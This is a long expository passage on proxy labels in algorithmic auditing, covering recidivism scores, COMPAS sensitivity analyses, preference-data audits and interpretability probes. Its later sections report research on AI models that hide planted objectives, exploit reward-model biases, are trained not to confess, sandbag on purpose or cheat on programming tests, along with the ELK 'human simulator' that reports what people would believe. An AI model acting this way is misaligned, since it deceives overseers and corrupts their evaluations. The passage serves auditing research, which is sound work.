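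In *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues trained linear models on the same three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions), using the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They again selected the top 3 percent of patients and found the same pattern. The models differed by less than five percentage points in the share of each outcome that their selected patients accounted for, but by more than ten in the share of selected patients who were Black.

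The researchers also counted the patients whose selection depends on the label. They combined the three predictions into a weighted average and varied the weights, from all on cost to all on illness. Nearly 5 percent of patients would be selected under some weights but not others. The researchers then kept a single label and varied the model, allowing any linear model that fitted the label almost as well as the best one. This changed the selection for only about 1 to 2 percent. By the paper's definitions, the 5 percent is a share of all patients and the 1 to 2 percent is a share of those selected, so the real difference is probably larger. For this programme, choosing the label therefore deserved more attention than improving the model's fit.

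If the programme has room for 10 percent of patients, more than half of those selected are the same however the three labels are weighted. Watson-Daniels and colleagues think this lends confidence to the decision to prioritise the patients who are selected under every weighting. This holds only if the labels don't share an error, but all three overlook patients who never see a doctor.

Public agencies already use combined predictions. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which ranks homeless people for housing services, adds up the predicted chances of a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking and at least four emergency room visits within a year. In the hospital data, a mixture of 5 percent cost and 95 percent illness selected the largest share of Black patients and still did reasonably well on both outcomes. But the researchers chose the weights to maximise that share, so the result doesn't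 show that the mixture measures need better than illness alone.

The obvious labels to compare for recidivism are rearrest, reconviction and reincarceration, but all three depend on the police. Suppose that courts convict 60 percent of arrested people in both neighbourhoods of the earlier example. Among people with no arrest in the first period, the reconviction rate in the second period is then 13.2 percent in A and 7.1 percent in B. Models trained on rearrest and on reconviction both rank A as riskier than B, and each does very well when tested against the other's label. But in World 1, people in B are more likely to reoffend, so both models have the order wrong. The two labels agree because every conviction begins with an arrest, so both miss the crimes that never lead to one.

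Disagreement between labels is more useful to an auditor than agreement. If a model trained on returns to prison ranks parolees as much higher risk than everyone else, and a model trained on new convictions does not, technical parole violations are a likely reason. The auditor can then read some of those parolees' files. The comparison alone doesn't show which label is closer to reoffending, since new convictions miss crimes too.

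### Estimating the truth from several labels

Like the earlier method for correcting imperfect labels, a *latent class model* relies on agreement between several labels. The analyst assumes that each person belongs to one of two hidden classes, those who reoffended and those who didn't. Software then searches for the class sizes and label error rates that best explain how often each combination of labels occurs.

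Such methods usually need at least three labels because, with fewer, the model has more unknowns than the data can determine. Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations, whose shares add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the share of people who reoffended and, for each label, how often it is "yes" among people who reoffended and how often it is "yes" among people who didn't. With only two labels, the data supply three numbers and the model has five unknowns.

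The count is this low only because the model also assumes that the labels' errors are independent, meaning that a reoffender missed by one label is no more likely than other reoffenders to be missed by another.

In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend and police detect 250 of them. Three agencies keep files on the detected offenders, and each file independently includes 80 percent of them. A latent class model fits these data perfectly but estimates that only 250 people reoffended, half the true number, because the files would look the same if the other 250 had not reoffended. The class it finds is people detected by police. Adding more files of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in the wrong number.

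### Testing for a forbidden outcome

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns discriminant validity into a statistical test that needs only one label for the intended concept. The auditor chooses a permissible outcome that is a reasonable proxy for the concept, such as rearrest, and an impermissible outcome that the model isn't supposed to predict, such as race. If a score predicts race as well as it predicts rearrest, there is little reason to believe it measures the risk of reoffending.

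A valid score may still predict the forbidden outcome to some extent, just as a good depression questionnaire correlates somewhat with anxiety. The test therefore compares the two outcomes instead of setting a limit on one:

1. Recalibrate the score separately for each outcome. Using cases set aside for this purpose, the auditor fits one S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability of rearrest and another that turns it into a probability of being Black. Statisticians call this Platt scaling.
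2. On fresh cases, calculate each person's loss for both outcomes. With log loss, a forecast of 80 percent for something that happens has a loss of 0.22, and a forecast of 20 percent has a loss of 1.61.
3. Subtract the loss for the permitted outcome from the loss for the forbidden one. A positive difference means that the score predicted the permitted outcome better for that person.
4. Apply a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The auditor ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds the ranks of the positive differences and subtracts the ranks of the negative ones. The model passes if the total is further above zero than chance would explain.

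The test starts by assuming that the model predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the permitted one, and limits the chance of a false pass to 5 percent. It doesn't set a similar limit for false failures. A model may fail because it does predict race too well, or because the sample was too small to show that it doesn't. Coston therefore calls a failure inconclusive and recommends collecting more data first. If the model still fails, developers should reconsider what they are predicting instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

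When there are several permitted outcomes, the auditor ranks all of a person's losses together and checks whether the forbidden outcome tends to rank worse than chance would explain. This test is slightly too lenient, because Coston defines success as predicting every permitted outcome better than the forbidden one. If there are three permitted outcomes, a model could pass by predicting two of them better than the forbidden outcome and the third worse.

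### The law school case

Coston first applied the test to an invented admissions tool built on real student records. The tool used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year law school grades would be above the median. The table gives the AUC for each of the three permitted and two forbidden outcomes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Outcome | Status | AUC |
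|---|---|---|
| First-year grades above the median | Permitted | 0.63 |
| Overall grades | Permitted | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | Permitted | 0.76 |
| Race (white or not) | Forbidden | 0.89 |
| Gender | Forbidden | 0.50 |

The tool passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes in that test for 45.7 percent of students, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent of students. Coston then trained a version with a method designed to remove information about race. Its scores had a correlation with race of 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the original, but it did not pass either.

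Both versions would have passed the audit for race without the recalibration. About 93 percent of the students in the data are white, while about half have first-year grades above the median. The raw scores predicted above-median grades, so they were usually far too low as estimates of the probability that a student is white. Recalibration corrects this and shows how much the scores could reveal about race.

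Recalibration only partly stops differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, although Coston also argues that it solves this problem. Very common and very rare outcomes are still easy to predict with a small loss. Suppose an admissions office assigned scores by flipping a coin. After recalibration, the forecast for every student would be a 93 percent chance of being white, which has a loss of only 0.07 for each white student. The forecast for first-year grades would be 50 percent, with a loss of 0.69 for everyone. Race would appear to be better predicted than grades for 93 percent of students, so the coin would fail the test.

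An example in the paper's appendix shows the same effect. About 8 percent of applicants come from the highest income group. The tool could barely distinguish them from the rest, with an AUC of 0.54. Yet its loss was lower for income than for overall grades in 92 percent of cases, which is also the share of applicants outside the highest income group.

The figure of 91 percent for race is therefore weak evidence, and the result for the second version doesn't show that any information about race remained in its scores. The AUCs are more informative because they don't depend on how common an outcome is. The original tool's AUC was 0.89 for race and at most 0.76 for any permitted outcome, which is good reason to worry about it. An auditor could account for how common each outcome is by measuring how much the score improves on a constant forecast for that outcome and comparing the improvements.

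### COMPAS and the young

Earlier research had shown that a defendant's age and past offences can predict rearrest about as well as more complex models do, so Coston tested whether COMPAS scores do more than identify young defendants. The permitted outcome was rearrest within two years, and the forbidden outcomes were being under 25 and being Black.

| Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|
| Rearrest | 0.702 |
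| Under 25 | 0.690 |
| Black | 0.679 |

COMPAS passed neither test. Because there were two tests, a standard correction required the smaller p-value to be no higher than 0.025. The p-value for race was 0.0255, just above that limit, and the one for age was close to 1. If race had been the only test, the usual limit of 0.05 would have applied and COMPAS would have passed. An appendix to the paper lists it as passing on that basis.

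The clear failure on age is less damning than it looks. About 45 percent of the defendants had a new arrest, but only about a fifth were under 25, judging from the error rates in the paper. Forecasting the base rate for everyone would give an average log loss of about 0.69 for rearrest and 0.51 for being under 25, a gap of roughly 0.17. The gap for COMPAS was 0.14, so it improved on that forecast slightly more for rearrest than for being under 25. This problem does not affect the race test, because about half of the defendants were Black, so the narrow failure on race is better evidence than the result for age.

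A pass would not have shown that rearrest is a good proxy for reoffending. The oracle that predicts every arrest perfectly has zero loss for rearrest, so it would pass easily with age or race as the forbidden outcome, even though it misses all undetected crime. Coston acknowledges this limitation, calling rearrest a debatable choice of permitted outcome and using it only to illustrate the method.

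Failing the test doesn't show that a score is wrong about reoffending either. In the two-neighbourhood example, the model gives people in B scores of 0.119 or 0.17 and people in A scores of 0.22 or 0.34. Each score identifies the neighbourhood, so the model would fail a test with neighbourhood as the forbidden outcome. It would fail in all three worlds, including World 2, where its scores are exactly right.

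### How much hidden crime would change the conclusion

A sensitivity analysis starts with an assumption about how many reoffenders the police missed. The analyst then varies the number to see when a conclusion changes. Fogliato and colleagues developed such an analysis for risk scores in their 2020 paper. They write α for the share of a group who reoffended without being rearrested, and call these people "hidden recidivists". The other quantities they need are available from the records. Each is a share of the whole group:

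| | Not flagged as high risk | Flagged as high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | p₀₀ | p₀₁ |
| Rearrested | p₁₀ | p₁₁ |

If there are no false arrests, all the hidden recidivists are in the row of people who were not rearrested. The auditor doesn't know how many of them the tool flagged. The true false positive rate, which is the share of people flagged among those who did not reoffend, therefore lies between

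(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) and p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

The true false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool failed to flag, lies between

p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) and (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

Both rates are lowest if the tool flagged every hidden recidivist and highest if it flagged none. The share of flagged people who reoffend ranges from p₁₁ / (p₀₁ + p₁₁), if the tool flagged no hidden recidivists, to (p₁₁ + α) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁), if it flagged them all.

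ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* supplies the counts for white defendants in Broward County, treating medium and high scores as flagged. Of 2,454 people, 966 had a new arrest, or 39.4 percent. The tool had flagged 505 of them and missed 461, a false negative rate of 0.48. Of the 1,488 without a new arrest, it had flagged 349, a false positive rate of 0.23. (*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) uses the same counts but says that the 966 "reoffended", which is the substitution that this analysis is meant to examine.)

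Fogliato and colleagues set α at 0.12 for white defendants, because that would raise their reoffending rate to 51.4 percent, the recorded rearrest rate for Black defendants. Twelve percent of 2,454 is about 294 people. The limits are then:

- False positive rate: (349 − 294) / (1,488 − 294) = 0.05, and 349 / (1,488 − 294) = 0.29.
- False negative rate: 461 / (966 + 294) = 0.37, and (461 + 294) / (966 + 294) = 0.60.

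Both ranges are wide, but the two rates can't vary independently because both depend on how many of the same 294 people the tool flagged. The next table shows how they change together.

| Share of hidden recidivists flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | Flagged people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| 23% | 23% | 54% | 67% |
| 52% | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All | 5% | 37% | 94% |
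| *Black defendants, from arrest records* | *45%* | *28%* | *63%* |

The extreme rows are possible but unlikely. Fogliato and colleagues expect hidden recidivists to have scores across the range. The 52 percent row is the expected result if police were equally likely to catch any white reoffender, whatever their score, because the tool flagged 52 percent of those who were arrested.

### What happens to the racial gaps

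In the analysis, the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants remain even if both groups reoffend equally often. The false positive rate is then at most 29 percent for white defendants, compared with 45 percent for Black defendants. The false negative rate is at least 37 percent for white defendants, compared with 28 percent for Black defendants. A common reply to ProPublica was that the gaps come from different rearrest rates and would be expected to disappear if the groups reoffended equally often.

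The gaps may even be larger than they appear in the arrest records. If the tool flagged between 23 and 52 percent of the hidden recidivists, neither gap is smaller than in the records and at least one is larger. Outside that range, one gap shrinks while the other grows. Fogliato and colleagues prove that, with error rates like these, hidden recidivism among white defendants can't shrink both gaps at once.

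Northpointe's defence, that a high-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups, is more sensitive to unrecorded reoffending. The records support it, since 59 percent of flagged white defendants and 63 percent of flagged Black defendants were recorded as reoffending. But if the tool flagged half of the hidden recidivists, the white figure would rise to about three-quarters, while the Black figure would stay at 63 percent. The tool would then be harsher on Black defendants by the company's own standard.

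Very little hidden crime is enough to cast doubt on that defence. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS might fail a regression test for equal calibration at an α of 0.04, depending on how the hidden recidivists were distributed, and would fail at 0.07 under any distribution. In a different test, which compares the groups at each score from 1 to 10, 20 hidden recidivists were enough for COMPAS to fail if all of them had a score of 8. The number rose to 30 when the researchers limited how many could share a score.

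Accounting for undetected crime can also make an apparent bias disappear. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk assessment tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data. Like the state commission's own tool, it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. It would be well calibrated for them if about 1,000 of the more than 31,000 white offenders had reoffended without being caught, which would mean police missed only 6.9 percent of white reoffenders.

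Ranking accuracy is just as uncertain. The AUC for white defendants in the COMPAS data is about 0.69. If α is 0.05, the true value could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If α is 0.12, it could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

### Choosing the amount of hidden crime

The analysis shows what follows from a given α, but the auditor has to justify that α with other evidence. The scenario of 12 hidden recidivists per 100 white defendants also assumes that police caught every Black reoffender. Fogliato and colleagues make this assumption to keep the presentation simple, and suggest reading α as the *extra* hidden recidivism among white defendants. But the size of the gaps depends on the total in each group. Applying their formulas to ProPublica's counts gives the following ranges, in percentage points:

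| Hidden recidivists | Black minus white false positive rate | White minus Black false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 20 |
| 12% of white defendants | 16 to 40 | 9 to 32 |
| 12% of Black defendants | 3 to 36 | 6 to 25 |
| 12% of both groups | −2 to 55 | −5 to 37 |

Both gaps keep their direction if only one group contains hidden recidivists. If both groups do, either gap could disappear or slightly reverse, but only if the tool flagged nearly all the hidden recidivists in one group and almost none in the other. An auditor who thinks such a split is unlikely can still conclude that the gaps are real, but that conclusion depends on a judgement about hidden recidivists as well as on the records.

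The third row matters because evidence from 16 states suggests that police arrest white offenders more often than Black offenders for robbery and assault. The extra hidden recidivists may therefore be Black for those crimes, while for drug crimes they are more likely to be white. A single α for all offences obscures this difference, so an auditor would do better to analyse violent and drug arrests separately.

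Fogliato and colleagues used the COMPAS records to try two standard methods of estimating hidden crime from arrest data. Both methods assume that police catch reoffenders at a constant rate within each racial group. The first also assumes that some people are certain to reoffend, and the second that the features perfectly separate people who reoffend from people who don't. With the first method, the researchers estimated that police had missed 12 to 18 percent of white reoffenders, depending on the type of model. With the second, they estimated about 55 percent. They attribute the gap to the models' poor performance and to the assumptions, which are unlikely to hold.

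ProPublica's mistake in building the dataset also affects the calculation. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* finds that correcting it lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent but has little effect on the error rates. If the correction removed the same proportion of rearrested people among white defendants as it did overall, their rearrest rate would be about 31 percent instead of 39. With an α of 0.12, the false positive rate would then lie between 0.07 and 0.28 and the false negative rate between 0.34 and 0.62. These ranges are close to the original ones, so uncertainty about α affects them far more than this mistake does.

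Accounting for false arrests would require a further assumption about how many people police arrested for crimes they hadn't committed. Selective release is a separate problem, because none of these figures cover defendants who stayed in jail. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) uses causal models for sensitivity analysis of both proxy labels and selection bias in one framework. The auditor still has to decide how large each bias could plausibly be.

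## Audits of preference data and of a model's internal representations

An auditor who can see only a model's outputs and its labels has few ways to tell whether a label has replaced the intended concept. With a language model, an auditor can also examine the comparisons the developer trained it on, to see which features of an answer raters rewarded, and the numbers the model computes while it answers.

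### Three senses of having a concept

A model can have a concept such as truth in three senses. Its outputs may match the concept, so that its answers are true. It may represent the concept internally, so that someone could tell from its internal numbers whether a statement is true. Or it may use that representation to decide what to write.

If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, the model may still represent Canberra as the capital. It may also represent the fact that raters approve of agreement, and answer on that basis. In that case, training it on more geography would not correct the answer. A model that always writes what raters approve of is harder to notice when they approve of the truth, because it will then pass every test.

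Another possible explanation for the false answer is a fault in how the model weighs evidence. Language models often have to accept new information from a prompt, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) presents evidence that in doing so they give too much weight to a user's unsupported claim. The user would see the same answer about Sydney under either explanation.

### A reporter that repeats what people would believe

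*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes how training could produce a model that represents the truth but reports something else. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery, choosing among plans too complicated for people to follow. A prediction model forecasts what the security camera will show after each plan, and people judge the forecast video.

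Some plans would leave a fake diamond in front of the camera. To forecast the resulting video correctly, the prediction model has to represent the swap in some form. The developers therefore train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the prediction model's internal calculations. They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer.

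Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the prediction model's knowledge into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If people label 1,000 simple cases correctly, both reporters match every label. If people mislabel ten, the simulator still matches all 1,000 labels but the translator matches only 990, so training favours the simulator. When a plan later swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's is that it is there.

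Here Y\* is whether the diamond is in the room, and Y is what a person would say about it. The labels can't distinguish the reporters, much as arrest records couldn't distinguish the three worlds with different crime rates. But here the prediction model already contains the missing information, though it may be hard to extract.

The argument shows that a human simulator is possible but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails. They also think that direct translation may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, since the prediction model has already computed what is happening in the scene. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest for solutions that drew 197 proposals, most of which explored approaches the organisation had already considered.

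### Finding the features that raters reward

A developer can look for such problems in the labels before training on them. Earlier studies checked whether raters favoured particular features, such as length or flattery, but they could test only features that someone had already thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automatically finds the features raters favour.

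The method starts by turning both answers in a pair into embeddings of 1,536 numbers each and subtracting one from the other. The result reflects how the answers differ, but no single number in it has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then rewrites the difference as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

embedding of A − embedding of B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a pattern the network learned from the whole dataset, and each z measures how strongly that pattern appears in this pair. Training makes the sum as close as possible to the original difference while allowing only about four of the 32 z values to be nonzero in a typical pair. The network therefore has to learn patterns that are each useful on their own, such as one for emojis. A positive z means that answer A shows more of the pattern, and a negative z means that B does.

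Next, a language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes how the two answers differ. To check the description, a second model reads 300 other pairs and picks the answer in each that fits it better. The researchers keep only the features for which these choices correlate significantly with z.

Only the last step uses the raters' choices. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

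P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, which they include because raters often prefer longer answers. They use β to calculate how much an answer's predicted chance of winning changes when it has more of the feature than the other answer.

The first two steps alone show what a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair are flattering, the labels can't show whether raters like flattery. Movva and colleagues found that two datasets whose raters had received the same instructions differed greatly in what they could measure. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. The answers in Community Alignment came from one model, which the developers had asked for "diverse values", and differed more in content.

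### Seven datasets and their conflicts

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven widely used datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
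| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

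LMArena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two models' answers. Its users voted against refusals more strongly than against any other feature. When researchers read the pairs with high values of the refusal feature, they found models correctly refusing toxic requests while the other answer was often unsafe. Raters for HH-RLHF, another preference dataset, favored refusals. Developers often mix such datasets, and a model trained on the mixture would learn from contradictory labels.

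The pairs suggest that the result for sustainability comes from answers that raised the topic when the question had nothing to do with it. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters describe themselves as politically centre or left. A reward model could still learn a general penalty for sustainability and apply it when a user asks how to cut a household's emissions.

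To test whether they could repair a dataset, the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, then trained a small reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. Its accuracy on other subjects, including maths, did not change measurably.

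The regression shows only that refusals and lost votes are correlated, but the relabelling experiment is causal evidence that those labels had made the reward model unsafe. However, the experiment does not train a language model with the reward model. The new labels also record the researchers' judgement instead of the users'. A developer may want that, but it is a choice about Y\* that doesn't follow from the data.

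The same change also affects how people compare finished models. Reversing the 1,000 labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on LMArena's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The list of features is incomplete. On average, predicting raters' choices from the features gave 67 percent of the improvement over guessing that a reward model gave. For HH-RLHF the figure was only 30 percent, so a developer who read the list would miss most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset. Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. If raters had compared the shop chatbot's invented claims about 8K televisions with honest answers, the method might have listed a preference for definite answers. That preference sounds harmless, and the list would not show that the definite answers were false.

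### Compressing choices into principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), summarises preference data as a short list of written rules. The name refers to constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges answers by a set of written principles. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

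1. A language model reads each pair, with the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers count how often it agrees with the raters.
5. They keep the principles that agree more often than they disagree, ranked by the margin.

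As a final test, a language model receives the principles and predicts choices it has not seen. On ordinary human preferences, GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them. This is weak evidence about the principles, because the model already agreed with most raters. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels and repeated the test. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27 percent without principles to 66 percent with principles drawn from only 65 pairs, so the principles carried information about the labels.

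Movva and colleagues compared their method with the older Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. Forty-three of their 50 features significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of the older method's 50. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. It tends to produce broad principles, such as answering with specifics, which may be easier to discuss but can hide a narrow problem. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the methods, who accept that the two can complement each other.

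Neither method can identify which feature caused a choice when several occur together. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The choice fits a preference for small classes, which is what people assume, but it also fits a preference for whichever name comes first in the alphabet. Similarly, if flattering answers are usually also well formatted, raters' choices will fit a preference for either flattery or good formatting.

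As a remedy, after each choice the system described in plain language the preferences it had inferred from it, and people could correct them. In experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and films, these corrections improved predictions of later choices. The corrections are still imperfect evidence, because people are often wrong about why they chose something.

### Searching for a planted objective

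Clean preference data don't guarantee a good model, so auditors also examine the model itself. Researchers need a model whose objective they already know to test whether they can discover a hidden one. Marks and colleagues built such a model for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) and gave it to four teams who didn't know the objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe the training and repeat it on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B.

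The planted objective was to exploit biases in reward models. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases, including supposed preferences for film recommendations and for unnecessary decimal places. They then rewarded it for acting on some of these biases and for hiding that it did so. The model learned to add odd details to its answers, and in the replication it also exploited biases left out of this later training.

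Three of the four teams found the objective. Auditors got some useful evidence by having the model write text other than its usual replies. When it wrote the user's next message, 1.2 percent of the samples revealed information about the biases, compared with 11.4 percent when it continued a text about the assistant in the third person. Auditors also examined the model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the synthetic documents.

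In the replication, both writing tricks failed once the model had finished its training in concealment. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, not trained on the documents, contained a promising feature. The feature became active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. But it also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers already knew which behaviours to look for when they found it. They are unsure whether it would have led a team without that knowledge to the objective.

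A planted objective resembles an accidental one in some respects. Models do learn to exploit reward models, and the planted behaviour extended to new cases, as an accidental one might. But a model that learns to flatter from thumbs-up clicks hasn't been trained on documents explaining that it flatters, so it may contain no explicit description of the behaviour for an auditor to find. On the other hand, developers don't usually train a model to hide an accidental flaw, and ChatGPT's users noticed the sycophancy of April 2025 within days.

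### How much access helps

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They planted 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour, which is a generous standard.

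| Access given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuation of plain text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and samples of the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat and control over the first words of the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat and internal adjustments meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

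Access to a model's internals helped with some models, but less than the best tools that used only text. The honesty adjustments hurt the audits because they often made a model admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The average success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 percent for the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training.

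Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a large difference in one case, where the models were sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in eight when features about AI governance prompted it to ask the right questions. In another case, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

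Deference to users is the behaviour closest to sycophancy. Auditors using ordinary chat found it in 17 of 64 runs. With summaries from an automated tool that holds long test conversations, they found it in 41. An auditor who asks only single questions could easily miss a model that gives way after the user objects.

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable one might make better use of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model. Auditors can miss planted behaviours too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, some of which underperformed on purpose in certain conditions, and the auditors could not reliably identify which ones.

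### Features inside reward models

Reward models are a natural place to look for accidental substitutions. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model whose scores an auditor can trace to a few readable features. *SAFER* (2025) searches existing reward models for features related to safety. *SteerRM* (2026) uses the same answer in different formats to find features that respond to formatting, then suppresses them.

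*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines changes to answers that shouldn't affect which one a reward model prefers. In one example, a reward model correctly preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July as the date on which the Declaration of Independence was signed. The researchers then added a warning to the correct answer saying it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the wrong answer calling it helpful and safe. After these changes, the reward model preferred the wrong answer. The researchers reduced the number of wrong preferences without retraining the reward model by suppressing features that became unusually active after such changes.

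All of these repairs require someone to decide what is irrelevant. Formatting is easy to rule out when testing factual accuracy, but a numbered list can make a recipe more useful. The added warning is harder to judge, because a person who didn't know the date might reasonably trust an answer less if it came with a warning that it was misleading.

An auditor can also misread a feature. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on pieces of reasoning with high and low rewards. Its features separated the two groups well, but most of them tracked whether a piece contained a complete solution. An auditor who labeled them "good reasoning" would have repeated the original mistake of substituting a proxy for the intended concept.

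### Features that a model doesn't use

Auditors often look for a concept with a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict the concept from a model's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that those numbers contain the information, but a model can represent the right answer without using it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer 74 percent of the time on questions that the model had just answered wrongly, compared with about 2 percent for guessing.

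An auditor has to change a feature and see whether the output changes to find out whether a model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried this with a probe for truth in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and split its internal numbers into features with a sparse autoencoder. They then ranked the features twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only about 12 percent of the top features were in both lists.

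Removing features that were in both lists changed up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on changed about 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12 percent of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only ones. An auditor who deleted the features closest to the probe might have believed that the model's representation of truth was gone, even though most of its answers stayed the same.

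Finding the influential features did not make the model honest either. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only four from "false" to "true", without improving the model's accuracy. The features affected which word the model chose, but they did not control whether it lied or told the truth.

A failed probe can also mislead. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found parts of the model from which a probe could recover little about the count, even though replacing the contents of those parts changed the answer.

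A probe that works for one form of a behaviour may also miss another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) distinguish giving in to the user on a fact from adopting the user's opinion. They trained probes on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on both. The table gives the AUCs.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 |
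|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions look much the same internally. In Llama they differ, so an auditor who had tested a probe only on factual questions would miss many cases in which the model adopted a user's opinion. Baez and colleagues also adjusted Llama's internal numbers to reduce sycophancy. A single adjustment for both kinds lowered the rate of opinion sycophancy to 14 percent at best, while separate adjustments lowered it to 7 percent. They caution that other differences between their sets of examples may have affected the results.

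### Deciding which features are unintended

An auditor can find a feature, name it correctly and show that the model uses it, but still can't tell from the model whether the feature is a fault. Reddit users prefer answers that take a critical stance, and Community Alignment raters prefer answers that don't. A developer who wants frank advice and one who wants encouragement would disagree about which of these features to keep and which to remove.

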